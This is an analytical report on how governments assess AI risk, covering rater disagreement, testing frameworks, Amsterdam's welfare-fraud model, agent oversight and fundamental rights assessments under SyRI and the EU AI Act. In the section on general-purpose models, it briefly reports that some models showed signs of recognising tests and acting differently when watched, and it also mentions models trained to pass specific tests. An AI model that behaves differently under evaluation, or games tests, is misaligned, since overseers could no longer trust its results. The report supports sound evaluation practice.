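If a risk level depends on who fills in the form, a risky system can avoid review because its assessor was optimistic. Researchers have measured how much people disagree when rating harms, though not with the government tools. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested software that helps people who build AI applications think of possible harms. The 42 participants considered four uses of language models, including an email summariser and a maths tutor, and listed 989 possible harms. Seven people with experience in responsible AI then rated the harms for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale, with three raters for each harm.

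The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If P is the share of cases on which two raters agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

kappa = (P − C)/(1 − C)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The researchers used a weighted version, which gives partial credit for close ratings. The average kappa was low, at 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. If two officers sorted 100 uses into low and high risk and would agree on 50 by chance, a kappa of 0.14 would mean they agreed on 57.

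One harm was that an incorrect AI summary of an article might damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters scored its likelihood at 1, 4 and 3, and its severity at 1, 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters who gave higher scores may have known more about how journalists use such tools. They argue that people's backgrounds affect what they regard as harmful, and that finding "more or better raters" won't solve this. They recommend involving people the application may affect.

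These figures probably understate how consistent government assessments are. The raters worked from short descriptions of harms and of applications that were still at the idea stage. Government officers assess a particular use in their own agency and can ask colleagues about it. The Australian federal tool also gives them descriptions of five levels of consequence for each risk. Kappa can also be low when most ratings fall in the same category, even if raters often agree. But the Farsight raters were specialists, whereas a government assessor may be a project officer with little experience of AI. The federal descriptions also depend on words such as "noticeable" and "significant".

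Some mistakes cancel out when a tool adds up many answers, but not when the highest rating decides the risk level. Suppose all eight risks in a federal assessment are really low, and an officer has a 10% chance of wrongly rating each one medium. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 57% chance that the officer will rate at least one medium, triggering an unnecessary full assessment. This errs on the side of caution, but it could take up a lot of staff time.

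The redesigned New South Wales tool should reduce disagreement, because officers no longer choose the risk level. Two people are more likely to agree on whether a chatbot collects health information than on whether a privacy breach would be "moderate" or "major". Agreement doesn't make a rating correct, since officers would also agree if the tool rated every use low. CSIRO reports testing the tool's ease of use with non-technical staff and specialists, but it gives no figure for how often they chose the same answers. The state could measure this by having four officers separately assess the same 50 uses. At 15 minutes per assessment, the test would take 50 hours of staff time, not much more than one assessment used to take.

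## What counts as evidence

A reviewer needs some reason to believe a team's rating of its own system. If the housing team writes that its chatbot gives accurate advice, the reviewer could take the team's word, read its documents, look at test results, or wait to see how the chatbot does with real applicants.

### From a signature to monitoring

An official's statement that a system meets a criterion is the weakest evidence. It establishes little beyond who is answerable if the claim is false. Governments still rely heavily on such statements. Canadian departments answer most of their impact questionnaire this way, and the US Office of Management and Budget requires a signature from the person who accepts the risk of a high-impact system.

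Documentary evidence includes descriptions of training data, plans for handling complaints, and the impact assessments that American agencies must write for high-impact AI. Such documents show that somebody did a piece of work, and they let others look for gaps in it. They can also settle questions that tests can't, such as whether the agency has legal authority. But a policy on correcting errors doesn't prove that anyone corrects them.

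Results on test data show how often a system was right on a known set of cases. Suppose the chatbot answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake. A chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing that, so the team can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1%. At 20,000 questions a year, an error rate just below 1% could still mean nearly 200 wrong answers. The estimate holds only if the test questions resemble the ones people will ask, and a real applicant may type half a sentence on a phone and leave out a fact the chatbot needs.

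A badly chosen measure can make test results worthless. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification*, guidance for British police, warns against using accuracy (the share of all predictions that are correct) for tools that estimate the probability of rare events. If 3% of claims are fraudulent, a model that never flags a claim is 97% accurate.

A trial in real conditions adds the users, staff and data that a test leaves out. It may show that officers ignore the tool, or that applicants misread correct answers. But small trials miss rare problems. An error that affects one applicant in 2,000 has about a 22% chance of appearing in a trial with 500 people. A trial can also harm those who take part, unless staff check each result before acting on it. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to test purchased AI in real-world conditions, where practicable, but does not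 require a trial.

Monitoring after launch covers the most cases and can detect changes in the system or in the people who use it. American agencies must monitor high-impact AI, with tests and periodic human review where feasible. But monitoring finds harm after it has happened, and only if someone measures it. For example, a count of complaints won't include people who never applied because they believed a chatbot's wrong answer.

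This order is only a rough guide. A careful test on 5,000 realistic cases can reveal more than a short trial in which nobody recorded the errors.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case connects these pieces of evidence to the conclusion they are meant to support. It consists of a claim about the system, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. Engineers use the method for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, where nobody can run enough trials to show directly that the system is safe.

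For the housing chatbot, the claim might be that it will not put eligible people off applying for the rent subsidy. The argument could have three steps:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot rarely misstates the rules | Correct answers to 490 of 500 test questions, including 150 from people with limited English | The rules change after the test |
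| It never tells people that they don't qualify | Trial logs in which it passed every such question to staff | Applicants phrase the question in ways the trial didn't cover |
| Staff find and correct its mistakes | Records of weekly checks on 50 conversations, and of calls to people who got wrong advice | Staff skip the checks when they are busy, or applicants leave no contact details |

Laying out the evidence like this makes gaps easier to see. A security certificate supports none of these steps, however impressive it is. The reviewer can also challenge one step at a time, for example by asking whether 50 conversations a week are enough when the chatbot has nearly 400.

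The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, which had undermined its safety case. Writing down what would undermine each step, as in the third column, partly remedies this problem, and works better if someone outside the team does it.

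### Testing in the US, the UK and Singapore

The US memorandum requires an agency to test high-impact AI before launch in a way that reflects the outcomes it expects in the real world, and to prepare a plan for reducing risks. If the agency can't inspect the system's inner workings, it must test another way, for example by sending its own evaluation data to the vendor and getting the results back. It must also reassess the system after significant modifications, including updates that make earlier evaluations misleading.

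The memorandum doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a pass mark, so an agency could meet the testing duty with 50 easy questions. The independent reviewer might object, but would have no standard in the memorandum to cite. For expected benefits, the memorandum accepts "qualitative analysis" in place of metrics.

British teams have much more detailed advice and no obligation to follow it. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a blog post from the Central Digital and Data Office, introduced a testing framework for the whole public sector after a trial version in June 2025. Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025) sets out the framework itself. It uses "testing" for checks on the whole system, including its databases and screens, and "evaluation" for judging the model inside. The work has seven stages:

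1. In planning, the team records the main risks and writes down targets, such as a maximum error rate.
2. In data preparation, it checks for missing values and for groups or regions with too few examples.
3. During development, it compares the model's results on training data with results on new data. A drop from 99% to 85% suggests that the model has memorised its examples.
4. In validation, it tests the complete system in realistic and difficult conditions. Testers then recommend deployment, deployment with conditions, or more work.
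5. Before launch, it confirms that staff can override the system, reverse its decisions and shut it down, and times how long a shutdown takes.
6. At deployment, it runs the full process again in the live environment and records who approved the launch.
7. In operation, it monitors errors and changes in the data, and retests the model whenever it changes.

Nine modules describe tests of qualities such as fairness, resistance to attack and performance under heavy load. The right test depends on the technology. If a fixed rule gives a benefit to people with income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000, Boban recommends testing it on someone who meets both conditions, someone who fails one, someone who fails both, and someone who earns exactly £20,000. For a language model, people also have to judge whether answers are correct and suitable.

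One suggested measure, how often staff override a system's decisions, needs careful interpretation. Boban notes that a high override rate may mean that staff distrust the system or that it is performing badly. A low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that staff approve everything without looking. A team could tell which explanation of a low rate is right by mixing in some cases with known errors and counting how many the staff catch.

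Boban describes the framework as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and departments can adapt it. This flexibility suits a document that covers both typo correctors and medical diagnosis, but two departments can do very different amounts of testing and both report that they followed it.

Singapore's AI Verify combines a checklist with software that runs tests. Singapore's media and technology regulator launched it in 2022, mainly for companies, and a non-profit subsidiary of the regulator now runs it. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles, and the version for generative AI has 106 checks. For each principle, an organisation:

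1. looks up the outcome it should achieve, such as an assessment of a vendor's claim about accuracy;
2. carries out the process for achieving that outcome, in this case by putting together its own test set and running it on the vendor's model;
3. gathers the specified evidence, such as a record of that test;
4. marks the check "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and explains the answer if necessary.

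The organisation also runs technical tests. For traditional models, these cover fairness, explainability and robustness. The robustness test adds noise to the data and measures how much accuracy falls. For language models, the organisation uses benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. It then produces a summary report to show customers or regulators.

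Most of the 106 checks call for documents, so an organisation can complete much of the list without showing how well its system performs. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) stated that the toolkit did not assign a pass or fail. A government buyer should therefore read the test results rather than treat a completed report as approval. The check on vendors' accuracy claims would be worth copying into any public framework, because it replaces a vendor's statement with a result the buyer can repeat.

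| Evidence | United States (high-impact AI) | UK testing framework | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's statement | Required: signature accepting the risk | Recommended: record of approval | An answer for every check |
| Documents | Required: impact assessment | Recommended at every stage | Needed for most checks |
| Results on test data | Required, with no pass mark | Recommended; teams set targets | Technical tests, with no pass mark in 2023 |
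| Trial in real conditions | Encouraged for purchased AI | Recommended, especially for tools with user interfaces | Part of a check on reliability |
| Monitoring after launch | Required | Recommended | Several checks |

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did most of what these frameworks recommend, and its system still failed. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

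Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw followed Amsterdam's welfare AI project and published their investigation in June 2025. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city chose a model whose reasoning people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. It also consulted data protection officials and the consultancy Deloitte, who approved the project.

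#### What the first tests found

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
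| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the third, the false positive rate, they were 70% more likely. By the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, because flags on them were more often wrong. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

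The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Where an application had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Where it had not, they did the reverse. The gap in the city's chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap in the reliability of flags grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between parents and people without children. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

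Before the pilot, the city stated in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The entry also lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment.

#### What the live pilot found

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations, but the chance of finding an application that deserved one barely changed.

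The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the training data was quite unlike the group the model would be used on. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Part of the difference may have been chance. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the gap would be 22%. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. The real counts may differ, but a pilot of this size could easily be too small to show whether the model was biased. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

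The platform also reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists' account. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight because it is more detailed and uses outcome figures from the city. However, privacy law kept the reporters from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests for them, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

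The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model. The Pulitzer Center describes a human review of each one, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening. If it did, the city could not compare the two for bias, which was the comparison the pilot most needed.

#### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The team could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and Groot Wassink said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

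Some critics had objected for reasons that no bias test could settle. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and their representatives, told the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone's personal data was disproportionate. The city removed some variables in response but went ahead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the city had used every tool for responsible AI on "fundamentally a bad idea".

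Others questioned the decision to stop. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased. The criticism is fair, but it would have been stronger if the pilot had shown that the model did better than the caseworkers.

The tests before launch were still useful because they exposed serious bias in the first model before it could affect anyone. But the corrected model's good results on old applications did not predict what it would do with new ones. Amsterdam found some discrimination in a test without consequences, so the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts slightly overstates the problem when she says, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. Evidence from before launch is better for ruling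 systems out than for proving them fair. A city that wants proof needs a larger trial in which caseworkers judge the same applications and staff check every flag before it leads to an investigation.

### Evidence that vendors hold

Amsterdam built its own model, so the city could retrain it and show it to reporters. An agency that buys a model may see little more than a sales presentation and a summary of test scores.

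Those scores can be correct and still mislead. Suppose a vendor tests a fraud model on 1,000 claims, half of them fraudulent. The model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest claims, so 400 of its 450 flags are correct, or 89%. An agency then runs the model on 1,000 of its own claims, of which 3% are fraudulent. At the same error rates, the model catches 24 of the 30 fraudulent claims but also flags 97 honest ones, so only 20% of its flags are correct. To predict this drop, the agency would have to know how the vendor put together its test set.

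The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies that buy AI to document its known capabilities and limits, record where its training data came from, and test it continually. Agencies should also consider contract terms on monitoring and improvement. The Office's companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, covers federal contracts. Australia's federal government publishes model clauses for AI contracts, so agencies don't have to draft their own. But no clause can produce evidence that the vendor never gathered, and an agency with little bargaining power may not get the terms it wants.

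Agencies should also make sure that vendors don't train their systems on the test data, since a model can learn to pass a particular test without getting better at the job. The Office of Management and Budget allows an agency to test a system by sending its evaluation data to the vendor, but the agency then can't be sure that the next version wasn't trained on those questions. It could withhold half of its questions from the vendor and ask them only through the public version of the service.

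Even a cooperative vendor may not reveal the full training data, poor test results, or the errors other customers reported. An agency can partly make up for this with its own tests, which show how the system behaves on the agency's cases. These tests don't show why it behaves that way, so the agency will find it harder to predict how it will behave when those cases change.

### General-purpose models and agents

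A team can list in advance what a fraud model should get right, because the model produces one kind of output. This is harder for a chatbot built on a large language model. Testers can cover every subsidy rule and still not think of the applicant who asks whether to leave a violent partner before or after applying.

Developers' own safety tests don't fill this gap, because they examine the model and not the service an agency builds around it. In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that the acceptable level of mistakes varies between services, and that a service can fail in more places than the model alone, such as the databases it draws on. A hospital can accept far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk, even if both use the same model. The pilot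 therefore required outside firms to test complete applications that were live or about to go live.

Test results also go out of date when a supplier updates the model. The housing agency would need to rerun its 500 questions each time. If marking an answer takes two minutes, marking all 500 would take nearly 17 hours, or 200 hours a year if the model is updated monthly. Another model could mark the answers first, with staff checking a sample. The agency could also ask the supplier to keep the old version available until the new one has passed.

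Public benchmarks become less useful over time. Their questions end up in training data, and once the leading models all score near the top, the results no longer help a buyer choose between them. A private set of questions drawn from the agency's own work stays useful for longer.

A newer difficulty is that a model may behave differently when tested. In 2026, developers reported in system cards, the documents they publish about their models, that some models showed signs of recognising tests. This is a minor worry for the housing chatbot, since a model that has the subsidy rules wrong will probably get them wrong in a test too. It matters more for conduct, such as whether a model respects limits on what it may do. Testers can make their cases look like ordinary work, but agencies should also give more weight to records from real use.

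#### Agents and the New South Wales guidance

An agent is AI that plans and carries out a series of actions, such as reading an email, looking up a case and changing a record. Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps independently has a 99% chance of going right, the whole task succeeds only about 82% of the time. An agent may also wrongly change a claimant's record before anyone sees the mistake.

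The NSW Government describes Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) as the first guide of its kind in Australia. The guidance is voluntary, although the state's assessment rules also apply to agents. It recommends that each agent have a named owner, who defines what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what only people may do. The agent must not be able to change those limits.

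Agencies then gather evidence in two rounds. Before a pilot, they record how long the process takes now and how many errors it produces, for comparison with the agent. They choose a low-risk task, give the agent as little autonomy as possible, and decide in advance what would end the pilot. They also make sure they can export a timed record of the agent's inputs, actions and outputs in case someone challenges a result.

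Before full use, staff update the risk assessment, check which tools the agent can reach, and practise in a realistic setting how to take over manually and undo the agent's actions. Owners should watch for changes to the underlying model, and should normally look after no more than three to five agents each. Where several agents work together, staff should also check whether errors spread between them, because one agent may accept another's mistake unchecked.

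This is good advice about evidence, especially the practice takeover, which tests a safeguard that many teams would only describe. The guide is weaker on whether to use an agent at all. Its ten-item screening checklist includes unpredictable processes, high volume and little human intervention, and the more items that apply, "the stronger the case for an autonomous agent". Several of these features also make an agent riskier and harder to test, and an agency could tick every box for a system that cancels benefits.

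Australia's federal government has since written firmer rules. The Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) *Agentic AI addendum* to its technical standard says agencies must assign responsibility for agents and make people accountable for the resulting decisions. When the DTA announced the addendum in June 2026, it said authorised staff would be able to watch agents in real time, adjust their actions and stop them. Agencies would still have to show that staff were watching. If an agent updates 600 records an hour and its supervisor checks the dashboard every 30 minutes, the agent can change 300 records between checks.

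## Assessing effects on fundamental rights

Benefit recipients in Amsterdam objected that the city's screening of every applicant was disproportionate. Their objection applied however well the model worked, so it couldn't be resolved by test results alone. Assessments of fundamental rights are based on the standard method European courts use for such objections.

Fundamental rights are the basic rights that a constitution or treaty guarantees, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing. A few, like the ban on torture, are absolute. A government may limit most of the others if it can justify doing so, and the justification has a fixed order:

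1. Right: which right does the use affect?
2. Interference: what does the agency do that limits the right, to whom, and how seriously?
3. Legal basis: does a sufficiently clear law allow it?
4. Aim: does it serve a legitimate public purpose?
5. Necessity: does it help to achieve that purpose, and would something less intrusive work as well?
6. Proportionality: is the benefit large enough to justify the interference that remains?

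One AI system can affect several rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives the example of companion robots in schools, which may affect the right to education, the rights of the child and freedom of thought.

EU legislators went through these steps in 2026 when they banned AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people. They accepted that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but justified it by the need to protect other people's rights and by its narrow wording. The ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented, and providers of general tools need only take "reasonable and adequate" precautions.

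In a points score such as Canada's tool, a safeguard against one risk can offset a different risk. A rights assessment doesn't allow this, so an agency with no legal basis for reading people's bank records can't make up for it with excellent cybersecurity. Benefits count against harms only at the last step, after the agency has passed the others, and the agency has to justify the effect on each right separately.

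Some newer methods combine the two approaches. Mantelero wrote one for researchers who apply for EU funding. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that Mantelero's method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without using numeric scores or averaging across rights. A severe effect on equal treatment therefore stays visible even if the effect on privacy is slight. The Catalan data protection authority has released a free program that also rates each affected right separately, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. Both methods still rely on people's estimates of risk, which often differ.

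### A fraud score, step by step

Suppose a welfare agency has 20,000 claimants, of whom 600 have committed fraud, and enough staff to investigate 1,000 people a year. It is considering two risk scores, one that uses only the benefit file and another that also uses tax, debt and electricity records.

| How the agency chooses 1,000 people | Fraud cases found | Innocent people investigated |
|---|---|---|
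| At random | 30 | 970 |
| Score from the benefit file | 270 | 730 |
| Score with the extra records | 300 | 700 |

Both scores affect the privacy of all 20,000 claimants. They may also affect equal treatment if they flag some groups more than others, and the right to social assistance if the agency stops payments during an investigation. The interference is much more serious for the 1,000 people who may get a home visit than for those the software only scores.

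The agency next checks whether the law allows it to collect the data. A statute that lets it "verify claims" probably doesn't give it clear power to collect electricity records about people nobody suspects. Without that power, the agency has to drop the records or ask parliament to grant it, and it can stop assessing the second score. If parliament has already granted the power, the agency moves on to necessity, because protecting public money is a legitimate aim.

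Both scores find far more fraud than random checks. It is harder to decide whether the first score makes the second unnecessary. On a strict reading, an alternative counts only if it works equally well, and the first score finds 30 fewer cases. The second score therefore passes this step, and the assessor considers its extra data in the last step. An assessor who accepts alternatives that work nearly as well would reject the second score at this step.

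At the last step, the agency should look at what the extra records add. With them, it finds 30 more cases of fraud, worth €60,000 a year if each involves €2,000, and investigates 30 fewer innocent people. To do this, it collects the tax, debt and electricity records of 20,000 people, 19,400 of whom have done nothing wrong. Collecting them for a gain of €3 per claimant would be hard to defend.

The first score is harder to judge. It finds 240 more frauds than random selection, but 73% of the people it flags are innocent. Whether its use is justified depends largely on what the agency does next. A letter asking for one missing document is easier to justify than a home visit, and the agency could keep paying people until it has finished its inquiries. Such safeguards matter because they reduce the interference with people's rights.

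### The SyRI judgment

The District Court of The Hague applied the same kind of reasoning to a real system in February 2020. The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for fraud involving benefits, taxes and employment. Public bodies could pool up to 17 categories of data, including work, debts and housing, on people in a chosen area, and the system flagged those who might deserve investigation. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and others challenged the legislation behind it.

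The court tested that legislation against the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government argued that a risk report had no legal consequences of its own, but the court found that the report still had a significant effect on a person's private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. It left open whether the legislation was clear enough to serve as a legal basis, because the legislation failed at a later step.

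The SyRI law failed because it did not strike a fair balance. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, even to the court, and had no duty to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. People therefore could not check or contest the result. The government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, which created a risk of bias against people with low incomes or a migration background. The court could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk. The court also found too few limits on the large amount of data and too little independent review beforehand. It declared the provisions non-binding, and the government did not appeal.

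The judges did not need to decide how many fraud cases would justify the intrusion, as in the example above, because the secrecy made it impossible to show that the balance was fair. An agency that publishes its indicators, informs claimants and tests for bias would answer most of the court's criticisms. It could still lose on proportionality, which is why benefit recipients objected to Amsterdam's more open model.

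### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 legally requires some deployers of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the requirement covers bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services, except when they use AI in critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It therefore applies to a private hospital that provides a public service, but not to an ordinary company that screens job applicants with high-risk AI.

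The assessment has six elements. The second column shows how the welfare agency might complete them for its first score.

| Required element | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The score selects claims, and caseworkers decide whether to investigate |
| The period and frequency of use | Once a month for two years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All 20,000 claimants, especially those with irregular earnings |
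| The specific risks of harm to them, given what the provider has disclosed | Innocent households fall into debt while they wait for payment |
| How human oversight will work, following the provider's instructions | A caseworker reads the whole file before opening an investigation |
| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | A named manager can suspend the score, and staff answer complaints within five days |

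The six elements listed in Article 27 do not include legal basis, necessity or proportionality, and the article does not prohibit deployment after a bad result. The Dutch government could probably have supplied all six for SyRI and still lost in court. An agency that wants to know whether its system is lawful has to add the missing steps itself. Article 27 allows it to do so, and to decide against using the system.

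The deployer must finish the assessment before first using the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, or on one by the provider. It must update the information when something changes. It must also notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises the AI Act, by sending it the completed template, but doesn't have to wait for approval. The deployer may be exempt from notifying when an authority has allowed a system into use early for exceptional reasons such as public security.

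#### The overlap with data protection

Public bodies that process personal data in risky ways already have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which must cover the necessity and proportionality of the processing. Much of the groundwork is the same for a fundamental rights impact assessment. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form, uses a single description of the project and the AI system for both assessments.

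Fundamental rights assessments and data protection assessments differ in scope. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, accepts that a good data protection assessment should consider all fundamental rights, but observes that most organisations concentrate on data security. Some harms come instead from automation or design. For example, encrypting a claimant's data will not help if the claimant can't reach anyone who can correct a wrong flag.

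#### What the 2026 amendment changed

Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but the final text of an amendment delays the duty by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, records that the European Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June.

Many public bodies will have longer to comply. If a system was on the market or in service before that date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the European Union's explanation, this grace period applies to a system's type and model. A welfare agency that first installs a product in 2029 therefore seems to have until August 2030 to comply if another agency bought the same product in 2027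 and it has not changed since.

The legislators also relaxed the link with data protection assessments. In the original wording, reproduced by the legal website Springlex, the rights assessment "shall complement" a data protection assessment that already meets some of the obligations. Deployers may now cross-reference the data protection assessment or copy parts of it. EDRi does not object when the earlier document covers the point, but fears that some deployers will cite it for everything and never do the rights assessment. The new wording doesn't permit that, since it applies only to obligations the deployer has already met. An authority would have to read both documents to notice the omission, and FPF reported in 2026 that several countries had yet to appoint their authorities.

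The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, must also produce a template. In April 2025 the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) urged the Commission to consult the public on it and to issue guidance. A draft appeared on 16 November 2026, with an explanatory notice. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), so the template may have the same gaps. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

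### Methods that go further

#### The Dutch assessment

Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. It is a guide for discussion among people with different jobs, including lawyers, data scientists and the officials who will use the results. They work through four parts:

1. Why: the problem, the goal, the public values at stake, the legal basis and who is responsible.
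2. What: first the data and its quality, then the type of algorithm, its accuracy and how well people can explain it.
3. How: what staff will do with the output, what role people play in the decision, and how the agency will inform the public and monitor the system.
4. Fundamental rights: whether the use affects any rights and whether the agency can justify it.

The fourth part has seven steps. The group identifies the rights, looks up any specific legislation on them, and judges how serious the infringement is. It then states the aims, checks whether the algorithm is suitable for achieving them, looks for less intrusive means, and weighs the aims against the infringement. These steps largely follow the courts' reasoning, so a use that fails one of the last three is at serious risk of being unlawful.

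With this order, a team may spend weeks on data and accuracy before it discusses whether a less intrusive method would be enough, and by then it may be reluctant to give up the project. The welfare agency could avoid this by going through the fourth part briefly at the start and returning to it once it has test results.

#### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the European Union. Its committee on AI adopted the HUDERIA methodology in November 2024. The method covers effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and governments are free to use other methods. It has four elements:

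1. In the context-based risk analysis, the team describes the system, looks for risk factors in its purpose, design and setting, and maps the possible effects. It then decides whether the system needs the remaining steps.
2. In the stakeholder engagement process, the team identifies who is affected, considers how its own background limits what it sees, and chooses how to consult people.
3. In the risk and impact assessment, it judges each harm by its scale, the number of people affected, how far anyone can reverse it, and its probability.
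4. In the mitigation plan, it tries first to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and only then to compensate them. The plan also covers access to remedies.

The team repeats the work as the system or its setting changes. For the fraud score, avoiding harm could mean leaving out the electricity records, while paying interest on benefits the agency wrongly withheld would be the last option. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, lists among HUDERIA's strengths a "stop option", which allows for abandoning a system, but regards HUDERIA's tools for engaging the public as still under development.

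#### The European Law Institute's model rules

In 2022, the European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, published model rules that legislators can adopt for assessing algorithmic systems in public administration. The rules list systems that always need an assessment and systems that are exempt, and the authority screens the rest with a questionnaire. When an assessment is needed, the authority writes a report on the system's purpose, performance and effects, including those on fundamental rights and on the administration itself.

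For high-risk systems, an independent board of experts also audits the authority's report, and the public can comment. The authority must address the audit and the comments in its final report. In the fraud example, the experts might find that the 270 cases came from a test on old claims, and claimants might explain that irregular earnings often look like fraud. This process would be slower than the one in Article 27, but authorities would find it much harder to treat as paperwork.

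#### UNESCO's ethical impact assessment

UNESCO published an assessment tool in 2023 to help governments apply its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Teams describe the project and consider whether AI is the right solution, then answer questions about each of UNESCO's principles. The tool suits governments outside Europe that want a common starting point. However, its principles, which include sustainability, are broader than legal rights and do not set out the ordered test that courts use.

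### Evidence from completed assessments

Few people have studied completed rights assessments. A team at Utrecht University guided 15 Dutch public bodies through the Dutch assessment and published the lessons in 2024. The project showed that agencies can complete the assessment with help, but not how they would have done alone. CECU thinks the method needs facilitation to avoid superficial answers.

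*Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) describes a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that draws on interviews with AI developers, vendors and users in fields such as social benefits and policing. Interviews can reveal what people find difficult, but Article 27 did not yet apply, so there were no compulsory assessments to examine. The Commission's trial of its template will give some early evidence on whether deployers understand the questions. Judging the quality of the assessments would require giving the same case to several agencies and comparing which harms they found.

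### Objections

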